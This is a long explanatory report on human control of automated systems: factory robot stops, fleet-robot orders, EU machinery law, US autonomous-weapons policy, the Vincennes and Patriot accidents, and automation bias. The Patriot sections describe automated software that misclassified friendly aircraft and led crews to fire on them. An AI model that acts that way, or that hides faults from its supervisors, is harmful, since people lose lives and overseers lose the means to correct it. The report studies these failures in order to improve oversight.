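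Those numbers can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. If somebody runs at 3 m/s, the required safety distance is 1.76 m. If worn brakes or a heavier load lengthen the braking time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, it is 1.62 m, which is 0.42 m more than the original setting. OSHA therefore advises employers to keep checking stopping performance and safety distances after installation. It also suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether anybody has altered a setting since the last inspection.

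People sometimes have to touch the robot. In hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm directly, and it moves only while the worker holds down a control. In power and force limiting, the robot may bump into people, but the integrator limits its speed and force so that contact doesn't injure them. The integrator must measure the contact force for each part of the body the robot might hit, and prevent contact with sensitive areas such as the face. Integrators often add distance sensors so that the robot works fast when nobody is near and slows down when someone approaches.

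### Giving orders to mobile robots

Mobile robots that carry parts around a factory usually get their orders from fleet software. A factory may own robots from several makers, so Germany's automotive and mechanical-engineering associations developed a common interface, VDA 5050. The fleet software and the robots use it to exchange short messages over the factory's network.

An order describes a route as a series of nodes, the places the vehicle must pass, and edges, the paths between them. It can include actions such as picking up a pallet. The fleet software releases the route in stages. The vehicle may drive along the released part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, shows where the vehicle will probably go next but doesn't give it permission to go there.

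For example, a vehicle is taking steel sheets from a store to a press, and another vehicle is in the corridor in front of the press. The fleet software sends the whole route but releases it only as far as the crossing before the corridor. The vehicle drives to the crossing and waits. When the corridor is clear, the software sends an update that extends the base to the press. An air traffic controller does much the same by clearing a flight only as far as a certain point. (The end of the base also limits how far the vehicle can go if it loses wireless contact.)

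The software can change the horizon but not a base it has already sent. To withdraw permission to drive the base, it has to cancel the order, and some vehicles can stop only at the next node. Designers of fleet software therefore have to choose how much of the route to release at once. A longer base keeps the vehicle moving but leaves less of the route open to change.

A worker near the vehicle can take control from the fleet software by switching the vehicle to manual mode. The vehicle's own scanner stops it when somebody steps into its path, so the wireless network can't delay the stop. VDA 5050 lets the vehicle report that stop and indicate whether somebody has to acknowledge an emergency stop at the vehicle or can do so remotely. The interface also has a pause command, but this is closer to a normal stop than a safety function.

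This arrangement protects pedestrians from collisions even if the fleet software sends a bad order. But a bad order could still send a vehicle to park in front of a fire exit, so somebody has to mark such places on the map in advance.

### A robot that may fall when it stops

Cutting the power to a conventional robot arm is usually safe because its brakes engage when it loses power. Humanoid and four-legged robots, however, need continuous active control to keep their balance, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the new rules. If somebody presses a button that cuts the power, a standing humanoid may fall on that person.

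If the robot falls stiffly, like a pole tipping over from its foot, the speed of its head on reaching the floor is:

speed = √(3 × g × height)

If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s, which is 28 times the speed limit for a robot arm in manual mode. A real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still injure somebody. Locking its joints wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over.

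It would be safer for the robot to stop its task, crouch or sit, and only then lose power, as in a Category 1 stop. This takes longer and requires working balance software, but a fault in that software may be why somebody pressed the button. No available motion is certain to be safe, so designers can't remove this conflict by giving the emergency stop higher precedence. They can make the robot lighter or give it a wide wheeled base, and employers can keep people outside the area where it could fall.

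The existing standards don't settle the matter. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance. ISO is therefore drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1. In June 2025, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, from Serbia's standards institute, recorded it as a working draft. By June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft under review, one stage further on. A committee draft normally still has to go through a wider vote and may change considerably.

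A separate study group at the IEEE, an engineers' association, spent 18 months looking for gaps in the rules for humanoids. Prather reports in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group called for new ways to test stability and falling. Without agreed tests, buyers can't easily compare makers' claims that their robots stop safely.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Unlike an ISO standard, it is binding on companies that sell machinery in the EU. Its Annex III sets safety requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which can change as the machine learns:

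- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

A robot that sorts parcels could therefore learn a better grip, but it must not learn to reach over the barrier for parcels on the next line. If it learns to do something dangerous, somebody has to be able to correct it. An independent body must also assess safety components that rely on machine learning in this way, so the maker can't certify them itself.

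Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless loader, must have a supervisory function where relevant. This function sends a human supervisor information about the machine and alerts them to dangerous situations. The supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine remotely or to move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

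This comes close to the command argument, because the loader may operate only under supervision. But the regulation also limits the supervisor, who can't use this function to steer the loader from a distant control room for ordinary work. That reduces the risk of uninformed interference. For learning machines in general, the regulation relies more on limits the maker sets in advance.

In 2026 the EU changed how these rules fit with its AI Act. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives 27 July as the date it took effect. Under the original AI Act, the maker of a machine with an AI safety component might have had to meet two overlapping sets of requirements. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley,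 explains that most of the Act's provisions on high-risk systems no longer apply directly to such machines.

The European Commission still has to add the additional AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace safety. Machine makers may therefore work for about 18 months under the regulation's own rules for self-evolving machines before the Commission adds these requirements.

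Many of the detailed standards are missing too. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers that until harmonised standards (those the EU recognises as a way to show compliance) appear, they must still assess risks using current technical standards and the state of the art. ISS lists the planned European version of the balancing-robot standard under the Machinery Regulation, but the project was approved only in January 2026. If that standard isn't ready in time, a company that wants to sell a factory humanoid in the EU in early 2027 will have to show by its own analysis that the robot can stop without falling on anyone.

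## How do armed forces delegate the decision to fire?

Armed forces divide the decision to fire among many people, most of whom do their part before anyone switches the weapon on. A commander can't put a stop button where anyone may press it, as a factory can. Factory rules rely on everybody near a machine wanting to avoid injury, but armed forces use weapons to injure people who hide, deceive and shoot back.

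### From the president to the operator

In the United States, the president and the defence secretary decide whether to use force and for what purpose. Commanders below them plan the operations and issue rules of engagement, which always allow self-defence. The table shows the chain of command for a missile battery that guards an airfield, with illustrative timings.

| Who decides | What they settle | How long before firing |
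|---|---|---|
| President and defence secretary | Whether to use force, and against whom | Weeks or months |
| Theatre commander | Which acts count as hostile, and where forces may operate | Days or weeks |
| Air-defence commander | Safe corridors, identification codes, how freely crews may fire | Hours or days |
| Battery commander | Which mode the system runs in | Minutes or hours |
| Operator | Whether to fire at this aircraft | Seconds or minutes |

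An air-defence commander uses one of three instructions to set how much of the decision to fire is left to a crew. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The crew may therefore shoot down an aircraft that doesn't identify itself under "free" but not under "tight".

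The operator decides only whether the aircraft meets conditions that other people have already set. A fully automatic weapon removes only this decision, the last row of the table, but the people who make the earlier decisions cannot look at the actual target.

Commanders remain responsible for decisions they delegate. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes them responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools they use, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

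### Mission command

Commanders don't have to send detailed orders down this chain. Mission command, which lets subordinates decide how to achieve a goal, goes back to Prussia. After Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst responded by educating officers to think for themselves. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the general staff from 1857, routinely gave subordinates this freedom because his armies were so large and spread out that he couldn't see most of what they encountered.

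On 6 August 1870, a Prussian divisional commander at Spicheren attacked on his own initiative, mistaking a whole French corps for a rearguard. Neighbouring Prussian units heard the guns and, also without orders, marched to the division's rescue. The French had withdrawn by night, but Prussian losses were heavier.

Mission command depends on subordinates being trusted to act within the commander's intent, and on their trusting the commander to back them after an honest mistake. It also depends on a shared understanding of the situation and the operation's purpose. The units that marched to Spicheren had never discussed that battle, but their officers had the same schooling and could guess what their neighbours needed.

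### Can a machine work to a commander's intent?

Suppose a commander orders a platoon to hold a bridge until a relief column has crossed, but the column crosses somewhere else. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of the order sees that the bridge no longer matters and asks for new orders. An armed robot with the instruction "fire at any armoured vehicle that approaches from the east before 18:00" stays where it is. If the relief column comes back from the east before 18:00, the robot fires at its armoured vehicles.

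There is still a reasonable case for delegating to a machine. It doesn't get frightened or ambitious, and if its software works, it won't attack a corps outside its assigned area in pursuit of a victory. An army can test the software in thousands of simulated fights, which it can't do with a lieutenant. Copies of the same program follow identical rules and can use identical maps. Language models have also weakened the old objection that computers need every instruction spelled out, since a commander can now state a purpose in ordinary words and the model can respond with clarifying questions.

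One argument against delegating the decision to a machine is that it may not understand what a commander leaves unsaid. A lieutenant knows without being told that the commander wouldn't want the relief column destroyed. Identical robots also make the same mistakes, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one can fool them all on the same day. Trust between a commander and a machine also can't be mutual, because the machine has no career to lose and doesn't need anyone to back it. A commander who trusts a machine is relying on its test record and the people who built it.

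On balance, current weapons suit detailed orders better than mission command. A commander can let a missile choose its path to a target, but can't rely on it to judge whether hitting that target still serves the operation. Agents based on language models might eventually be able to make that judgement. A fair test would check whether an agent drops its task once the purpose has lapsed, while an opponent feeds it false reports, because a good score for following instructions wouldn't show this ability.

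### Directive 3000.09

If trust in a weapon depends on its builders and testers, somebody has to check their work. The US military's policy for this is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and made the first major update in January 2023, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive.

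The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous. If an operator can watch and halt the engagement, the weapon is still autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes by itself on a ship the operator chose is semi-autonomous.

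The word "groups" makes the boundary less clear than it seems. An operator can select a column of tanks as the target group, then fire a missile that selects which tank to hit.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function. Exercising judgement does not require controlling the weapon by hand. A commander who decides where, when and why to activate a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves each shot.

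This standard is flexible enough that a determined official could probably argue that almost any weapon meets it. But a fixed rule strict enough for dropping a bomb in a city would leave a ship defenceless against a volley of missiles. The directive has firmer requirements elsewhere. Tests must show that a weapon finishes its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

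Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, on top of the normal weapons review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. Before the forces field it, a similar group reviews it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The 2023 edition exempts four kinds of system:

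- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle, ship or base against sudden or massed attack, and select equipment rather than people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The directive doesn't cover mines, though they select targets without further human intervention.

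The directive determines which weapons need the extra review but doesn't ban any. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it does.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose aims include adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive never had a fixed revision cycle before.

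CSIS wants the definition to cover whole "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. For example, one program could spot a vehicle, another could rank it as a threat, and a third could assign a missile before an officer clicks "approve". No single program would have both selected and engaged the target, but software would have done most of the selecting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions but not replacing them.

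The targeting doctrine revised in April has a new chapter on the future. According to NDTV, it envisages a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official, asked about it, said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

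The chapter is a forecast and the official was describing current practice, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could abandon that practice without violating the directive.

AI suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used in operations against Iran, held that the technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. It fell out with the Pentagon over this. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use. The memorandum also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. That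 makes clear who is in charge, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection, which was about reliability.

### How a ship's captain sets rules for Aegis

Warships have long had automatic modes. Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, combines radar, computers and missiles. It tracks everything in the air around the ship, helps to classify it and pairs threats with weapons. So much is automated because the crew may have little time to respond. A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon about 28 km away, a distance it covers in 93 seconds at 300 m/s or 31 seconds at 900 m/s.

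The crew enters "doctrine statements" in advance. These are if-then rules about tracks, which are the computer's records of individual objects in the air. The captain also chooses how much the system does when a track meets the conditions. In the more manual modes, a person has to act before a missile leaves the ship, while in the most automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

An invented rule against sea-skimming missiles might be:

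if range < 25 km, altitude < 100 m, speed > 250 m/s, closing on the ship and no friendly reply, then fire

An airliner climbing through 3,700 m at 195 m/s fails two of these conditions, so the rule does not apply to it, but a friendly fighter flying low and fast with a broken transponder meets all of them. The captain therefore has to know who else might fly through that airspace before activating the rule, and has to switch the rule off when that changes.

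### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian speedboats, when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used. US captains in the Gulf could fire first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. They had a recent reason to fire quickly, because in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

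The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar. The ship launched two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

*Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review on the causes of military accidents, reports the official finding that the Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, while the crew called out that it was descending.

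Investigators at the time blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack fit the evidence to it. Another explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number had been reassigned. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner 4474, and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. Aegis may have merged the two tracks under 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have been given the Navy aircraft's altitude. Alternatively, the crew may have misread a falling range as a falling altitude.

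Rogers had the authority to fire and the responsibility for firing, but he lacked part of the ability because he was acting on a false report. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because no automatic mode fired the missiles.

### The Patriots, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In its automatic mode, the software can fire at a tracked object it classifies as a threat unless the operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot systems were involved in three incidents with friendly aircraft.

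| Date | Aircraft | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | British Tornado | The system classified it as a missile that homes on radars | Both crew members died |
| 25 March | US F-16 | The Patriot's radar locked on to it, and the pilot fired at the radar | The missile wrecked the Patriot battery; nobody was hurt |
| About a week later | US Navy F/A-18C | Overlapping radars produced a false ballistic missile track | The pilot died |

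The Tornado case shows how a software classification can give a crew permission to fire. A crew may defend itself even under "weapons hold", so once the software had labelled the Tornado as a missile heading for the radar, the crew was allowed to fire at it. A person still approved the launch, and Britain's defence ministry found that the crew had about one minute to decide.

The battery that shot down the F/A-18C was reportedly in automatic mode when its crew was told to make the launchers ready, so once they were ready, the software needed nothing more to fire. If so, the crew unintentionally gave the order to fire by making the launchers ready.

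*Machine Failing* counts the three incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. That count is slightly odd, because in one of the incidents the Patriot was the one hit. The underlying problem is that even a low error rate can make most alarms false when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose friendly aircraft pass a battery 1,000 times for every enemy missile, and the system mistakes one pass in 500 for a missile. It then raises two false alarms for each real missile, so two alarms in three are false even though the system is right about friendly aircraft 99.8% of the time.

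The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly, as it had already done in exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had made sure the problem was fixed. Tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody corrected this or included it in the operators' training. The crews were inexperienced and relied too heavily on the computer's output, a tendency called automation bias. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

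### Did the accidents begin with the software contract?

Giving operators more control would have helped only to a limited extent, because a crew with one minute and a wrong identification has little basis for refusing to fire. *Machine Failing* therefore looks for the cause years earlier, in how the military buys software. The US military has usually used the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users test it near the end. By then most changes cost too much, so the forces field a system with known faults and expect the crew to cope with them.

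The best witness on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its contractor, RCA, who had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he pressed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and how fast. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on a scratch pad. He remembers the Navy reviewing the requirements in one meeting of a few hours. The official 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but doesn't mention RCA.

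An earlier Patriot failure fits the argument even better. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, a number that binary arithmetic can't store exactly, and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each tick. After 100 hours without a restart, the error was:

3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

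A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar was searching in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they assumed no crew would run the computer for that long. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The article's other accident is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship's navigation system had a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Factory robots have a single point of control to prevent this sort of confusion.

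Two older theories try to explain such disasters. One focuses on the people and organisations operating the system, on the grounds that well-trained crews with a good safety culture can manage dangerous technology. The other, "normal accidents" theory, is that some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems, where one fault quickly sets off the next. Normal accidents theory fits the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18C quite well, since few people would have predicted it, but it doesn't fit Dhahran at all, because the fault there was simple and a fix existed.

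The argument that the Vincennes's operators were partly at fault is stronger than the article suggests. Other Aegis ships used similar displays for years without shooting down an airliner, so the display can't be the whole cause. The captain of the Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it no threat, though his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gun battle. Jaffe's indicator would have made the false report less likely, but a calmer or more sceptical crew might have caught the error with the equipment they had.

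The article's argument about acquisition also rests on only four cases, three accidents and one success. The success was the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it with constant feedback from users, and fixed it within 12 hours when the surge in flights overloaded it. But that software scheduled aircraft and didn't control weapons. Nobody has counted how many weapons bought by the waterfall method worked safely.

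Even so, the argument is convincing for the Patriot, where the people in charge knew about the main faults before the war. But the chain of command from president to operator left out a contractor's engineers, who had decided years before anyone gave an order what the crew would see and how the system would classify a Tornado.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

A proposed US headquarters would bring the buyers, builders and users of autonomous weapons closer together. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The US military has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019.

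Project Agincourt, the team preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, set its deadlines in a memo of 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

Congress may not help. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and that only its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019 supports that reading. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For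 Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for the idea in the final bill was doubtful. The memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has.

Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply with industry. Nothing in the published plans changes who may authorise a drone to fire. The plans do include a new way of buying that is relevant to accidents like the Patriot's. National Law Review describes it as connecting operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasising rapid testing and fielding. Jaffe wanted early contact with operators for Aegis, but rapid fielding could make that contact less useful, because crews need time to find faults and engineers to fix them. The Army already plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery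 and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

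## Can a supervising human intervene in time?

A person who supervises a reliable machine may have nothing to do for weeks and then only seconds to prevent an accident. The authority to take over helps only if the person notices the problem, understands what the machine is doing, judges how far to trust it and still has time to act. Researchers have studied all these steps, but seldom in real emergencies or with current AI.

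### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest. The operators must also take over when the automation fails. They therefore handle the rare, difficult cases without the ordinary work that used to keep them in practice.

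A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. An operator who has only been watching tends to overshoot and correct, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own handling. People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual from operators who are out of practice.

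Operators who take over also need to know the current state of the process. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who has to take over suddenly must act without that preparation.

Closer monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch on a display where little happens. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also make decisions too fast, and from too much data, for anyone to check each one as it happens, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the human monitor. Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can't compensate any further.

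Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and her knowledge of particular plants, and didn't measure how often takeovers fail. Her argument concerns the failures that remain after automation, so it is compatible with automation saving lives overall. Airline flying, for example, has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators hardly ever get to intervene.

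### Failing to notice

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 staff and doctoral students from two Australian research institutions. Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by giving it a point to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

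In three of the four tunnel systems, the robot got stuck, which was fairly easy to see. In the fourth, it kept moving, but near the end of its mission it drove back into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot explored more of that system when nobody intervened, because most participants had interrupted it while it was doing well.

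### Misunderstanding the machine

The 11 novices in the experiment stepped in earliest, often because the robot had paused or come close to a wall. The five experts waited longer because they knew the robot could sometimes free itself. The novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot covered, whereas help from experts and people with intermediate experience improved its coverage. The novices were still as confident as the experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average against the experts' 6.8.

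Five experts is a small group, and only 19 people gave confidence ratings. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the differences are probably less certain than they look.

When pilots misunderstand their automation, they are often wrong about which mode it is in. On 6 July 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, were approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected a mode that began to make the aircraft climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This left the autothrottle in a "hold" mode, where it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed, but he assumed it would. The speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the crew tried to climb away too late. The aircraft hit a sea wall and three passengers died.

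*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation for medicine, cites this crash as a sign that the problem persists even in an industry that has worked on it for decades. It also reports that a senior pilot used the name "children of the magenta line" for colleagues who had come to depend on the autopilot and the coloured route line on their displays.

### Trusting the machine wrongly

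Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did when they fired on friendly aircraft. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person judged in ten rounds whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

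People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People were three or four percentage points more likely to switch in harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft.

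Switching answers isn't necessarily automation bias, however, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is the right thing to do. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, this time counting how often people switched to a wrong answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets made such a switch 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

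West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but they acknowledge they can't prove the training caused it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

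The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had AI advice in 44% of their five easier rounds, which would come to about 519 rounds. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include those in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, so there was nothing to change.

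Experts can do much worse than the cadets did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

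| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was absent or much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs, perhaps because volunteers paid per task have little reason to check the advice. The radiologists are an exception, since many of them read mammograms as part of their ordinary work.

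*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) tested how pilots respond to false satellite-navigation readings. Novices often kept trusting the GPS despite visible inconsistencies, even though they reported less confidence than the experts. Experienced pilots could also reason badly when clear cues were missing.

The "AI" in the aircraft and mammogram experiments was scripted, so these results show how people respond to advice labelled as coming from a machine. Language models might worsen the problem by giving wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no studies that tested it directly.

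### How long a handover takes

Even a person who would make the right decision needs time to take over. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this time with 26 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph, then prompted the driver to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 m.

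These times measure only how soon drivers took the controls. In the time test, a person also has to understand the situation and decide what to do. Pilots can take the controls within a second and still not understand the problem minutes later.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. About eight minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders.

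| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The copilot on the right takes the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| About 100 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

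The aircraft had been flying normally until the autopilot disconnected. If the copilot had kept the nose and engine thrust roughly where they were, it would probably have flown on safely until the speed readings returned about a minute later. Instead he climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost so much speed that the wings stalled. An A330's computers normally limit the angle of attack, but the loss of reliable speed data had switched off that protection. The other copilot announced the change of mode early on, but neither pilot mentioned a stall, even though the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds.

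The stall warning then misled the pilots. The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, as if this correct action had caused the stall.

The captain returned 166 seconds before the impact. The aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he had not seen the actions that explained why. Bainbridge described plant operators who gave themselves a quarter of an hour before taking over a process, but the captain did not have that time. The copilots had been present throughout, but neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

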